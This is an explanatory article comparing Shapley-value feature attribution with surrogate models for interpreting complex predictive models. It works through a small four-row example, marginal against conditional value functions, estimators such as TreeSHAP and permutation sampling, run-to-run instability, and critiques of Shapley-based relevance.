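# Shapley-value feature attribution and surrogate models: two ways to explain a complex model

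## Two kinds of explanation for a model's predictions

Feature attribution and surrogate modelling are two ways of explaining the output of a machine-learning model that is too complex for a person to follow. A machine-learning model is a function, fitted by a computer to past examples, that takes a description of a case and returns a number or a category. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark that a simple model is its own best explanation, since it represents itself perfectly and people can understand it. People can't follow a neural network with millions of fitted numbers, or a vote among a thousand decision trees, in the same way. Those who depend on such a model have to accept a partial explanation, and what it covers depends on the question they ask.

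Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model of this kind and refuses every applicant whose score falls below a cut-off. An applicant with a modest income, two missed payments and eighteen months at her present address is refused, and she wants to know which features lowered her score. The bank's auditor wants to know what rule the model roughly follows across all applicants.

An attribution for the applicant might list 40 points lost for missed payments, another 15 lost for the short stay at one address, and 5 gained for income. A surrogate for the auditor might be the rule that people with more than one missed payment mostly score below the cut-off unless they earn over 60,000. Both could be good explanations, but neither would do for the other person, because the list contains no rule and the rule does not divide the applicant's score into parts.

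### The terms

The *original model*, f, is the complex model to be explained. A *feature* is one of its input variables, such as income. A *prediction* is its output f(x) for one input x, such as the applicant's score. In machine learning, a prediction need not be about the future.

When a model works with images or text, its input variables may mean nothing to a reader. An image classifier, for example, may receive three colour values for every pixel, and a pixel-by-pixel explanation would not help a reader much. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, therefore divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and treat each patch as a single feature that is either present or greyed out.

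An *attribution* is a number that a method assigns to a feature for its contribution to one prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, open with the example of a passenger on the Titanic. Their model puts her chance of survival at 67%, against 32% for passengers in general. Being female accounts for all of the increase, while travelling third class lowers her chance and being an adult lowers it slightly. These contributions are easy to calculate because the model is a naive Bayes classifier, a simple type whose arithmetic splits into one term per feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted to produce the same kind of list for any classifier.

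Most models do not split up so neatly because their features interact. An *interaction* is a joint effect of two or more features that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate it with the logical expression "1 OR 1", whose value is 1. The result is uncertain when both inputs are hidden, but it is still certain to be 1 when only one is hidden. Someone who hides one input at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that neither input matters.

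In "1 OR 1", if a hidden input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected result with both inputs hidden is 3/4. Learning that either input is 1 raises the expected result to 1, a gain of 1/4. Learning that both are 1 also gives a gain of 1/4, although two separate effects of 1/4 would add up to 1/2. This shortfall of 1/4 is the interaction between the inputs. Štrumbelj and Kononenko account for interactions by considering every subset of the features and giving each feature its *Shapley value*, which is its average contribution over all orders in which the features could be revealed. Each input in the example receives 1/8, and the two values add up to the full gain of 1/4.

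A *surrogate* is a simpler model fitted to the original model's outputs. The bank's auditor would fit one to the original model's scores, not to records of which borrowers repaid. *Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the original model's on a stated set of inputs. It differs from accuracy, which is how often a model matches the truth, so a surrogate that faithfully copies an inaccurate model will make the same errors.

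Explanations also differ in scope. A *global* surrogate covers all inputs, while a *local* one covers only those near a particular input. Attributions are also local, since each set of them concerns one prediction. Local explanations are appealing because a model can be very complicated overall but fairly simple around one case. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) points out that a linear model has a single list of coefficients that describes how the features relate to the output for every case. Complex models have no such summary, but the relationships are easier to describe for one prediction.

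The drawback is that local findings may not hold for other inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that the features that matter near one input may differ from those that matter globally. They add that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. That is true if the surrogate matches the original model everywhere, but not necessarily if fidelity is an average. A rule that agrees with the bank's model on 95% of all applicants may still disagree with it on nearly everyone who resembles the refused applicant.

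### What each method delivers

A Shapley attribution consists of one number per feature, for one prediction. Nobody can run it on a new input. The applicant's "minus 40 for missed payments" gives no score for her neighbour, who missed one payment, and it gives none for her own application next year if her income has risen by then. To find those scores someone has to go back to the original model, and to explain them someone has to compute a fresh set of attributions. An attribution can't be wrong about new inputs, because it makes no prediction for them. (It can go wrong in other ways, for instance when a reader takes it for advice on what to change.)

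A surrogate is a second model. The auditor can run it on an applicant the bank has never seen, but its output may differ from the original model's. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, measured how often this happens. They fitted small decision trees, with at most 15 branching points each, to the outputs of trained neural networks, then compared each tree with its network on examples not used in the fitting. The last column below is the fidelity.

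| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Tree agrees with network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

Craven and Shavlik call these close approximations, and for trees of that size they are, but on the promoter task the tree contradicted its network on about one new example in seven. If the tree had been wrong every time the two disagreed, its accuracy would have been 14 points below the network's, but it was only 3 points below. With two possible answers, this means the tree was right and the network wrong in roughly two of every five disagreements. Those cases would please someone who wanted a good promoter detector, but they count as errors when the tree is used to explain what the network does.

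An explanation, whether a list of numbers or a simplified rule, is not much use unless somebody acts on it, and Ribeiro and colleagues give a case where doing so was clearly right. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back for testing. A local explanation of one prediction then gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Establishing that the classifier had picked up a quirk of the collection took both the explanation of a single post, which raised the suspicion, and the count over the whole training set, which confirmed it.

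### Where the methods came from

The two methods have separate origins. Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 to assess in advance a player's prospects in a game with several players (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", or the average amount a group gains when that player joins.

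The kind of surrogate the auditor wants came out of attempts to interpret neural networks. Many earlier methods for extracting rules required a special architecture or training procedure. Craven and Shavlik's method needed only the network's outputs, and they noted that it could therefore work on other opaque models too. In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied Shapley's idea to single predictions, with the features as the players and the change in the prediction as the payoff they share. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a small surrogate around one prediction.

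A year later, Lundberg and Lee published SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They grouped six existing methods, including LIME, into a single class and argued that Shapley values are the only member of the class with three properties they considered desirable. SHAP is now widely used. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, quote a count of more than 34,000 citations by May 2025, but object that popularity does not establish rigour.

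### Why people confuse them

Much of the confusion comes from vocabulary. Ribeiro and colleagues define an explanation as a model, g, chosen from a class of models that people can read, and a LIME explanation is literally such a model. Lundberg and Lee keep the letter g but broaden the definition. They propose viewing *any* explanation of a model's prediction as a model itself, which they call the "explanation model". By that definition, the applicant's three numbers are a model, so a reader could easily infer that attributions and surrogates are the same thing.

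The two methods' charts are also easy to confuse. LIME usually produces a short list of features with positive and negative weights, drawn as a bar chart, and a chart of Shapley values for the same prediction looks just like it. The shared vocabulary has a mathematical basis, but a Shapley attribution for one applicant does not predict another applicant's score.

### A model with four rows

An explanation of a model is hard to judge when nobody can read the model to check it. A model small enough to print in full avoids this problem. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) presents one with two yes/no features, x1 and x2, which allow only four possible inputs.

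| x1 | x2 | f(x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | -0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

They give the table in a more general form, with outputs 1 - 6α, 1 + 2α, 1 and 1 for any number α; the values above use α = 1/4. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), by the same three authors, presents the model as a small decision tree adapted from a textbook. They use it as a counterexample to the usual way of computing Shapley values for predictions, so it should not be taken as typical. It is useful because anyone can check a claim about it by looking at it.

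In the bank example, x1 = 1 means that the applicant is already a customer, and x2 = 1 means that she has a guarantor. Every existing customer scores 1. A new customer scores 1.5 with a guarantor and -0.5 without one.

The point (1,1) represents an existing customer with a guarantor. The output is 1 whenever x1 is 1, so removing the guarantor would not change it. Létoffé and colleagues distinguish attribution from *feature selection*, which identifies the features whose present values are enough to guarantee the prediction. At (1,1), feature selection identifies only x1.

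The table also contains an interaction. Gaining a guarantor raises a new customer's score by 2 but doesn't change an existing customer's score. If f were the sum of one term for x1 and another for x2, these two effects would be equal, so no such sum can reproduce all four rows. The direction of x1's effect also depends on x2. Being an existing customer rather than a new one adds 1.5 to the score without a guarantor and subtracts 0.5 with one.

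The rule "the score is always 1" is a crude surrogate for this model. Its fidelity is perfect on the two inputs with x1 = 1. Over all four inputs, it matches the model on only half, missing by 0.5 for the new customer with a guarantor and by 1.5 for the new customer without one.

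## Computing Shapley values for one prediction

At the input (1,1), the four-row model outputs 1, which is 0.25 more than its average output over the four rows. A Shapley attribution splits that 0.25 between x1 and x2. Before computing the split, the analyst has to choose, in order, an output to explain, the features that will share it, a baseline, a value function and an estimator. The first four choices define the correct split. The estimator only affects how close the computed split is to the correct one, so even a very precise result can fail to address the user's question if the other choices don't suit it.

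### The output, the features and the baseline

Many classifiers compute a score and then convert it into a probability, usually with the logistic function. Attributions for the score can differ considerably from attributions for the probability. Raising the score from 0 to 1 raises the logistic probability from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 3 to 4 raises the probability only from about 95% to 98%. Even if two features have additive effects on the score, the effect of one on the probability therefore depends on the value of the other. Both scales are valid, but readers need to know which one the attributions use.

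The next step is to decide what counts as one feature. Software often turns a category such as occupation into several yes/no columns, one per occupation. An explainer that treats each column as a separate feature will end up running the model on applicants with two occupations, or none. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by treating the conversion as part of the model, so occupation is a single feature. Grouping also reduces computation. In one test, *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) divides each image into a 4 × 4 grid, giving 16 features instead of thousands of pixels.

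Grouping features changes the attributions, though. Suppose a model outputs 1 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise. Each feature then gets 1/3. If two of them are merged, the merged feature gets 1/2, not the 2/3 that the two received in total when separate.

The baseline can be one input, such as a typical approved applicant, or a set of inputs, such as all the applicants in the training data. With a set, the attributions explain the gap between this prediction and the average prediction over the set. Explaining why an applicant scored below average will give different attributions from explaining why she scored below a typical approved applicant.

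### From subsets to Shapley values

The value function v(S) defines the model's output when only the features in a set S are known. For the four-row model, a simple rule is to hold the known features at their values in (1,1) and average the output over the unknown ones, with all four inputs equally likely.

| Known features | Rows that count | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | all four: -0.5, 1.5, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
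| x1 | (1,0) and (1,1): 1, 1 | 1 |
| x2 | (0,1) and (1,1): 1.5, 1 | 1.25 |
| x1 and x2 | (1,1): 1 | 1 |

Two features can be revealed in two orders. If x1 comes first, the value rises from 0.75 to 1 and then stays there, so x1 contributes 0.25 and x2 contributes nothing. If x2 comes first, the value rises from 0.75 to 1.25 and then falls back to 1, so x2 contributes 0.5 and x1 contributes -0.25. Averaging over the two orders gives x1 a Shapley value of 0 and x2 a Shapley value of 0.25, as Létoffé and colleagues also calculate. (The zero for x1 comes from two effects that cancel, not from x1 having no effect.)

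With more features there are too many orders to list, but many of them repeat the same comparison. What feature i adds depends only on which features came before it, not on how they were arranged. The formula therefore runs over subsets:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all n features and |S| is the number of features in S. The bracket is what feature i adds when the features in S are already known. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, because there are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (n - |S| - 1)! ways to arrange those after it. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S containing one of the other two features, and 1/3 when S contains both.

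The attributions for the same input depend on the baseline. The single baseline (0,0), a new customer without a guarantor, has a score of -0.5, which leaves a gap of 1.5 to explain. The four values become -0.5 with nothing known, 1 with x1, 1.5 with x2 and 1 with both, so the attributions are 0.5 for x1 and 1 for x2. Against the baseline (0,1) they are -0.5 and 0, and against either baseline with x1 = 1 they are both 0. Averaging the attributions over the four baselines gives the original 0 and 0.25. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes this averaging as a separate method, with the baseline drawn at random.

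### The four axioms

Shapley proved that, for a given value function, his formula is the only one that satisfies four conditions.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The values add up to the whole gap. | Σ φ_i = v(N) - v(∅) |
| Symmetry | Two features that always add the same amount get the same value. | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i or j, then φ_i = φ_j |
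| Null player | A feature that never adds anything gets zero. | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S without i, then φ_i = 0 |
| Linearity | The values for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the values for each game. | φ_i(av + bw) = aφ_i(v) + bφ_i(w) |

A game here is a value function, and v and w are two such functions. When v(N) is the prediction and v(∅) is the average output on the baseline, efficiency is the same property as completeness. The null player axiom is also called the dummy axiom.

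Linearity is the condition a sceptic is most likely to question, because it has less to do with fairness than with arithmetic. Sundararajan and Najmi defend it by arguing that an attribution forces a linear form on the model, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has. Lundberg and Lee instead rely on a 1985 result by Peyton Young that replaces linearity with a consistency condition. Under this condition, if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every subset as before, the feature's value must not fall. This leads to the same formula.

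The symmetry axiom has led to a dispute. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the model x1 + x2, where each feature is independently either 1 or 2. At (2,2) both features have the same value and the same role in the formula, but the feature that is more often 2 in the data gets the smaller attribution. They count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the result is sensible, because a feature value close to its own average does little to explain why the output differs from the output's average. This seems right if the baseline is an average. With the single baseline (1,1), each feature would get 1.

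Both sides agree that such cases arise because the axioms apply to the value function v, not the model f. Any value function has exactly one set of Shapley values, but the axioms don't determine which value function to use. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness result loses its meaning when there are several value functions to choose from.

### Filling in the unknown features

The most important choice of this kind is how to handle features that depend on one another. Janzing and colleagues use the model f = x1, where x1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability and x2 always equals x1. The model never uses x2. At the input (1,1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the two features.

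The *marginal* value function fills in an unknown feature from its overall distribution, regardless of the known features' values. If only x2 is known, x1 is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected output is 0.5. The *conditional* value function fills in unknown features from their distribution given the known ones. If x2 = 1, then x1 must also be 1, so the expected output is 1.

| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
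|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values of x1 and x2** | **0.5 and 0** | **0.25 and 0.25** |

Under the conditional version, whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, because the second adds no information. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets half, even though the model ignores one of them. The two versions gave the same values in the four-row calculation because its inputs were uniform, which made x1 and x2 independent.

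Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal version on causal grounds. They distinguish the facts about a person from the numbers entered into the program. Those numbers cause the output, however the facts affect one another. To find the effect of one number, an investigator sets it and lets the others vary as they normally would. The marginal version averages over that variation. Conditioning on that number also shifts the others, so their effects get mixed in.

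Sundararajan and Najmi show how far this mixing can go. They fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients, and the fitted model used only three of the ten available measurements. Conditional attributions computed from the training records were non-zero for the other seven. In a fairness audit, a result like this could make a model appear to use a feature that it doesn't use.

The argument for the conditional version is that the marginal version can use the model's output at inputs that never occur. In the coin example, these are (1,0) and (0,1). Using them does no harm when f = x1 everywhere, but a second model, x1 × x2, shows the problem. It agrees with the first on (0,0) and (1,1), the only inputs that occur. Yet the marginal values at (1,1) are 0.5 and 0 for the first model and 0.25 and 0.25 for the second. The conditional values are the same for both models because they depend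 only on outputs for inputs that can occur. Marginal values also depend on a fitted model's behaviour on impossible inputs, which may be little more than an accident of its training.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then assumed independent features to simplify the computation, which in effect produces marginal values. Janzing and colleagues regard this simplification as the correct method and the original definition as the mistake. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) follows the original definition and calls the conditional version standard. It also notes that the conditional distribution is usually unknown and must be estimated for each subset of features.

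The obvious estimate averages the model's outputs over the training records that match the applicant on the known features. Sundararajan and Najmi point out a problem with continuous features, such as income to the penny. If no other record shares any of the applicant's exact values, revealing any one feature leaves only her own record. The first feature revealed in each order then gets the whole gap, so on average all features get the same attribution, whatever the model does. Accepting near matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a more elaborate approach by Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021), which either models the features as a mixture of bell curves or gives more weight to nearby records. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values and When to Use Them* (2023) is about how to choose among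 the methods now available.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a third version, which uses knowledge of cause and effect. It sets a feature to its value and counts both the direct effect on the prediction and the effects through other features. In the coin example, if x2 determines x1, the causal values are 0.25 for each feature. If x1 determines x2, they are 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2. This version can therefore agree with either of the others, but the investigator has to know the direction of causation.

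The marginal version is the better default for explaining what a program does with its inputs. It needs no model of how the features depend on each other, and it gives zero to a feature the program does not use. The conditional version is suited to showing what each feature's value reveals about the prediction, whether or not the program uses that feature.

### Estimating the values

Calculating Shapley values exactly with the formula requires computing v for every subset of the features. Thirty features have just over a billion subsets, and if the baseline has 100 rows, each subset requires 100 runs of the model. Most estimators therefore either sample subsets or use the structure of a particular kind of model to avoid listing them all.

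*Permutation sampling* follows the definition. It draws a random order, starts with no features known, reveals them one by one and records each change in v. It repeats this for many orders and averages each feature's changes. It only needs to run the model and makes no assumptions about it. Each order gives one observation per feature and takes n - 1 new evaluations of v, because the first and last values are the same for every order. With ten features and 100 baseline rows, each order takes 900 runs of the model.

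The error falls slowly as more orders are sampled. In the four-row model at (1,1), each random order gives x1 either 0.25 or -0.25. After 100 orders, the average has a standard error of 0.025, and it takes 400 orders to halve that. The changes along each order always add up to the full gap, so an estimate satisfies completeness even when its individual attributions are inaccurate, and checking their sum can't detect the error.

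A cheap improvement is to follow each order with its reverse. In the four-row model, one such pair gives the exact answer. Fumagalli and colleagues explain why pairing works so well in general. Shapley values depend only on the differences between v for a subset and v for its complement, meaning all the other features. With two features, this is visible from the formula after some rearranging:

φ_1 = ½ [v({1,2}) - v(∅)] + ½ [v({1}) - v({2})]

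For the four-row model, this is half of 0.25 plus half of -0.25, or 0. Sampling a subset together with its complement measures the difference between them directly, so whatever they have in common cancels. Pairing is not guaranteed to help, because two related subsets represent the range of possible subsets less broadly than two unrelated ones. But in tests by Fumagalli and colleagues, unpaired sampling did worse on every dataset.

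*TreeSHAP* works only for decision trees and models that add up many of them, and it can be exact for these. A tree sends each input through a series of tests to a leaf, which holds the output. If the baseline is a single row, reaching a given leaf may require *a* features to come from the input being explained and *b* features to come from the baseline row. As the features are revealed in a random order, the tree's output comes from this leaf once all *a* features have been revealed, provided none of the *b* features has, and stops coming from it when the first of the *b* features is revealed. Averaged over all orders, the leaf adds its value times (*a* - 1)! *b*!/(*a* + *b*)! to the attribution of each of the *a* features, and subtracts its value times *a*! (*b* - 1)!/(*a* + *b*)! from the attribution of each of the *b* features.

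The four-row model is a tree with three leaves. It predicts 1 if x1 = 1, and otherwise 1.5 if x2 = 1 or -0.5 if x2 = 0. At (1,1) with the baseline (0,0), the leaf worth 1 adds 1 to x1's attribution. The leaf worth 1.5 needs x2 from the input and x1 from the baseline, so it adds 0.75 to x2 and subtracts 0.75 from x1. The leaf worth -0.5 needs both features from the baseline, and because its value is negative, it adds 0.25 to each. The totals are 0.5 for x1 and 1 for x2, the same as before. Because Shapley values are linear in the model, the software can add up the results for hundreds of trees and average them over many baseline rows. The amount of computation grows with the number of leaves, trees and rows, not with the number of subsets.

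Anyone who reports TreeSHAP values should give the software version. Sundararajan and Najmi had to ask the developer, Scott Lundberg, what the early version assumed about unknown features, and he replied that they followed a distribution implied by the tree. Janzing and colleagues note that the software later changed. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) identifies TreeSHAP's values as marginal Shapley values, which it calls interventional.

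*Deep SHAP* approximates Shapley values for neural networks. It compares the network's internal values on the input with those on a baseline, or reference, input. Working backwards from the output, it divides the change in each component's output by the change in its input to get a multiplier, and it chains these multipliers together until it reaches the features. Lundberg and Lee derive the method by assuming that the features are independent and treating the network as approximately linear.

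A two-step network shows the error that the second assumption can cause. Let the first step compute h = 2x1 + x2 - 1, and let the second output h if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Between the reference (0,0) and the input (1,1), h rises from -1 to 2 and the output rises from 0 to 2, so the multiplier for the second step is 2/3. Deep SHAP therefore attributes 2 × 2/3, or about 1.33, to x1 and about 0.67 to x2. The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, which also add up to 2. The approximation that makes Deep SHAP fast also causes errors like this one. Because Deep SHAP works through the network's components, its answer can depend on the network's wiring as well as its output.

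### How accurate the estimators are

Fumagalli and colleagues compared 11 general-purpose estimators, which only need to run the model, on eight tasks with between 14 and 101 features. For each task, they explained 30 randomly chosen predictions and allowed each estimator about 100 subsets per feature. They computed the exact Shapley values for comparison by going through every subset for the two neural networks and using TreeSHAP for the six tree-based models. The table gives the mean squared error of five estimators on three of the tasks, and each estimator's average rank over all the tasks it ran on.

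| Estimator | Film reviews, 14 features (×10⁻⁵) | Cancer, 30 features (×10⁻⁶) | Crime, 101 features | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 62 | 110 | 2.7 | 5.62 |
| LeverageSHAP | 7.7 | 32 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| RegressionMSR | 3.1 | 300 | 0.56 | 2.62 |
| FFD-RD | 160 | 0.64 | not run | 5.75 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.13 | 1.50 |

LeverageSHAP refines KernelSHAP, which obtains Shapley values from a weighted regression. RegressionMSR fits a set of trees to the sampled values of v and then corrects for the trees' errors. OddSHAP, which Fumagalli and colleagues introduce in the same paper, uses trees to find the important interactions and then fits only the part of v that affects Shapley values. OddSHAP came first on the four tasks with the most features and second on the other four. On the crime task, its error was about a twentieth of permutation sampling's for the same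 number of subsets.

This comparison comes from the paper that introduced OddSHAP, and its table includes the cases where OddSHAP lost. On the cancer task, FFD-RD had less than a sixth of OddSHAP's error. FFD-RD assumes that features interact only in groups of four or fewer, which held well enough for the tree models but badly for the neural networks. OddSHAP also needs a fairly large budget to show an advantage, and its own running time grows with the cube of the number of subsets, so it makes most sense when the original model is slow to run.

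All of these errors are distances from the exact Shapley values for a fixed value function and set of baseline rows. In practice, the rows are often a random sample, and a new sample changes the exact values.

### How far repeated runs disagree

Hwang and colleagues measured how much SHAP explanations change when the baseline sample changes. They trained five kinds of model on four main datasets. Keeping each trained model fixed, they computed SHAP values for the same people five times, each time with a new sample of 100 baseline rows. They chose 100 because SHAP's tutorials commonly use that size. For each of the ten pairs of runs, they checked whether the same features ranked highest.

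The results varied greatly between datasets. With an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables, and ordinary random samples, the leading feature differed in 4.4% of the pairs on German Credit, which has 988 loan applicants, and in 42.9% on Give Me Some Credit, which has 45,000 borrowers. For about two-thirds of the 9,000 borrowers tested from Give Me Some Credit, the five runs did not all give the same leading feature. The leading feature also differed between runs for some confident predictions.

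The attributions themselves mostly changed very little between runs. Almost no pair of runs looked unstable when measured by the ordinary distance between their two lists of numbers. The rankings probably changed because many features have attributions of similar size, so a small shift is enough to reorder them. Refused applicants tend to get a ranked list of reasons, which is the least stable way to present Shapley values.

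Using more baseline rows makes the results more consistent but takes more computing time. On Give Me Some Credit, the set of three leading features changed in 49% of pairs with 100 rows and in 19% with 1,600. A single run over the 9,000 borrowers with 100 rows took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Summarising the training data by 100 cluster centres made the runs agree closely with each other, but it also changed the baseline. For the decision tree on the same dataset, the three leading features differed from those computed with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random samples.

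Hwang and colleagues could not fully control which subsets of features the software sampled, so some of the disagreement on German Credit, which has 16 features, may come from the sampling. Give Me Some Credit has only ten features, and the budget of 1,024 covered every possible subset, so the baseline rows probably caused the larger disagreement there. Conditional values did not remove the problem either. With the FT-Transformer on a small diabetes dataset, the leading feature differed in 5.2% of pairs for conditional values and 7.1% for marginal ones, although the two calculations used different settings, so the figures are not directly comparable.

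A usable report therefore includes the model's output and its scale, the average output on the baseline, the value function, the number of baseline rows and how they were chosen, and the estimator and the number of subsets it used. It also includes a range over several runs for each attribution. Hwang and colleagues do this for one applicant in German Credit, to whom the model assigns a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Four of the 16 features are enough to show the problem.

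| Feature | Median attribution | Range over five runs | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 |
| Amount of credit | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 |

The median for existing credits is close to zero, but they ranked second in one of the five runs. An applicant who saw only that run might have paid off a loan to try to improve their score.

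## What can be concluded from a Shapley attribution

In the four-row model, an existing customer with a guarantor has attributions of 0 for x1 and 0.25 for x2. These values only divide up the gap between her score and the average, and they apply only to the stated baseline and value function.

Some useful conclusions do follow. With exact marginal values, a non-zero attribution proves that the model uses the feature, because the null player axiom gives zero to any feature that the model ignores. In an additive model, which sums one curve f_j per feature, the attribution has an especially simple meaning:

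$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

In an additive model, which computes a score by summing one curve per feature, a feature's Shapley attribution is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height over the baseline. If two applicants have income attributions of -10 and 5, their incomes account for 15 points of the difference between their scores.

Many readers also treat an attribution as evidence of what would happen if the feature changed. The next table compares attributions with the effects of changing each feature, for every input of the four-row model, with all four rows as the baseline. The last two columns show how the output changes if one feature switches and the other stays the same.

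| Input (x1, x2) | Output | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 | If x1 switches | If x2 switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.75 | +1.5 | +2 |
| (0,1) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | -0.5 | -2 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0.5 | -0.25 | -1.5 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0 |

### Features that score zero

In two of the four rows, x1 has an attribution of zero, yet switching its value changes the output by 0.5. The result is especially awkward at (1,1), where x2 gets the whole 0.25 even though x1 = 1 guarantees the output whatever the value of x2.

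A Shapley value close to zero can come from large effects that cancel, but people do read it as proof that a feature is irrelevant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues concluded that rules for admitting patients had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment if their Shapley values were close to zero. They may have been right about those rules, but the Shapley values alone did not prove it.

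Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, who have published examples of this problem since 2023, base their criticism on a precise definition of relevance. A set of features is *sufficient* for a prediction if every input with the same values for those features gets the same output, or an output within some chosen tolerance. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that has no smaller sufficient set inside it. At (1,1) the only such set is {x1}, so x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant, the opposite of what the usual Shapley values suggest.

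The mismatch can be arbitrarily large. In the general form of the table, where α can be any number, the attributions at (1,1) are 0 for x1 and α for x2. Setting α to 100 gives new customers scores of -599 and 201 and raises the guarantor's attribution to 100, although nothing has changed for any existing customer. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) traces the problem to the usual value function, which averages over inputs that have no bearing on why the model made this prediction. The paper also gives a classifier with four features in which the two that jointly guarantee the prediction score 0, while the two irrelevant ones score -0.042 and -0.208. Some of the classifier's outputs were chosen to produce this result.

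To answer the objection that nobody deploys models like these, Marques-Silva and colleagues give a model with two continuous features, x1 and x2, each between -0.5 and 1.5. Its output is x1 when x1 is at least 0.5. Otherwise, the output is x2 - 2 if x2 is under 0.5 and x2 + 1 if it is not. At (1,1), with inputs spread evenly over the square, the attributions are 0 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. But near (1,1) the output equals x1, so a small rise in x1 raises the output by the same amount and a small rise in x2 does nothing. This model's output still jumps at the boundaries, but Létoffé and colleagues claim that the same failures occur in smooth models. None of this shows how often they occur in models trained on real data.

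#### A value function for sufficiency

Marques-Silva and colleagues propose a repair that keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the value function. The new function gives a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. They took the idea from the study of voting, where in 1954 Shapley and Martin Shubik measured a voter's power by how often that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

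| Known features at (1,1) | Average output | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1.25 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values of x1 and x2** | **0 and 0.25** | **1 and 0** |

Under this value function, a Shapley value of zero does mean that the feature is irrelevant. Revealing another feature can make a set sufficient but never insufficient, so a feature's contributions are all 0 or 1 and cannot cancel. A relevant feature contributes 1 at least once, when it completes a smallest sufficient set.

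The new scores, however, don't reflect the size of each effect. Suppose the model is 100x1 + x2, both features are either 0 or 1, and the input is (1,1). Neither feature alone fixes the output at 101, so each gets a sufficiency score of 1/2. The usual Shapley values, with all four inputs equally likely, are 50 and 0.5, and most people who wanted to understand this model would prefer them. The sufficiency scores also depend heavily on the tolerance. If the analyst ignores differences of up to 1, x1 becomes sufficient alone and the scores change to 1 and 0.

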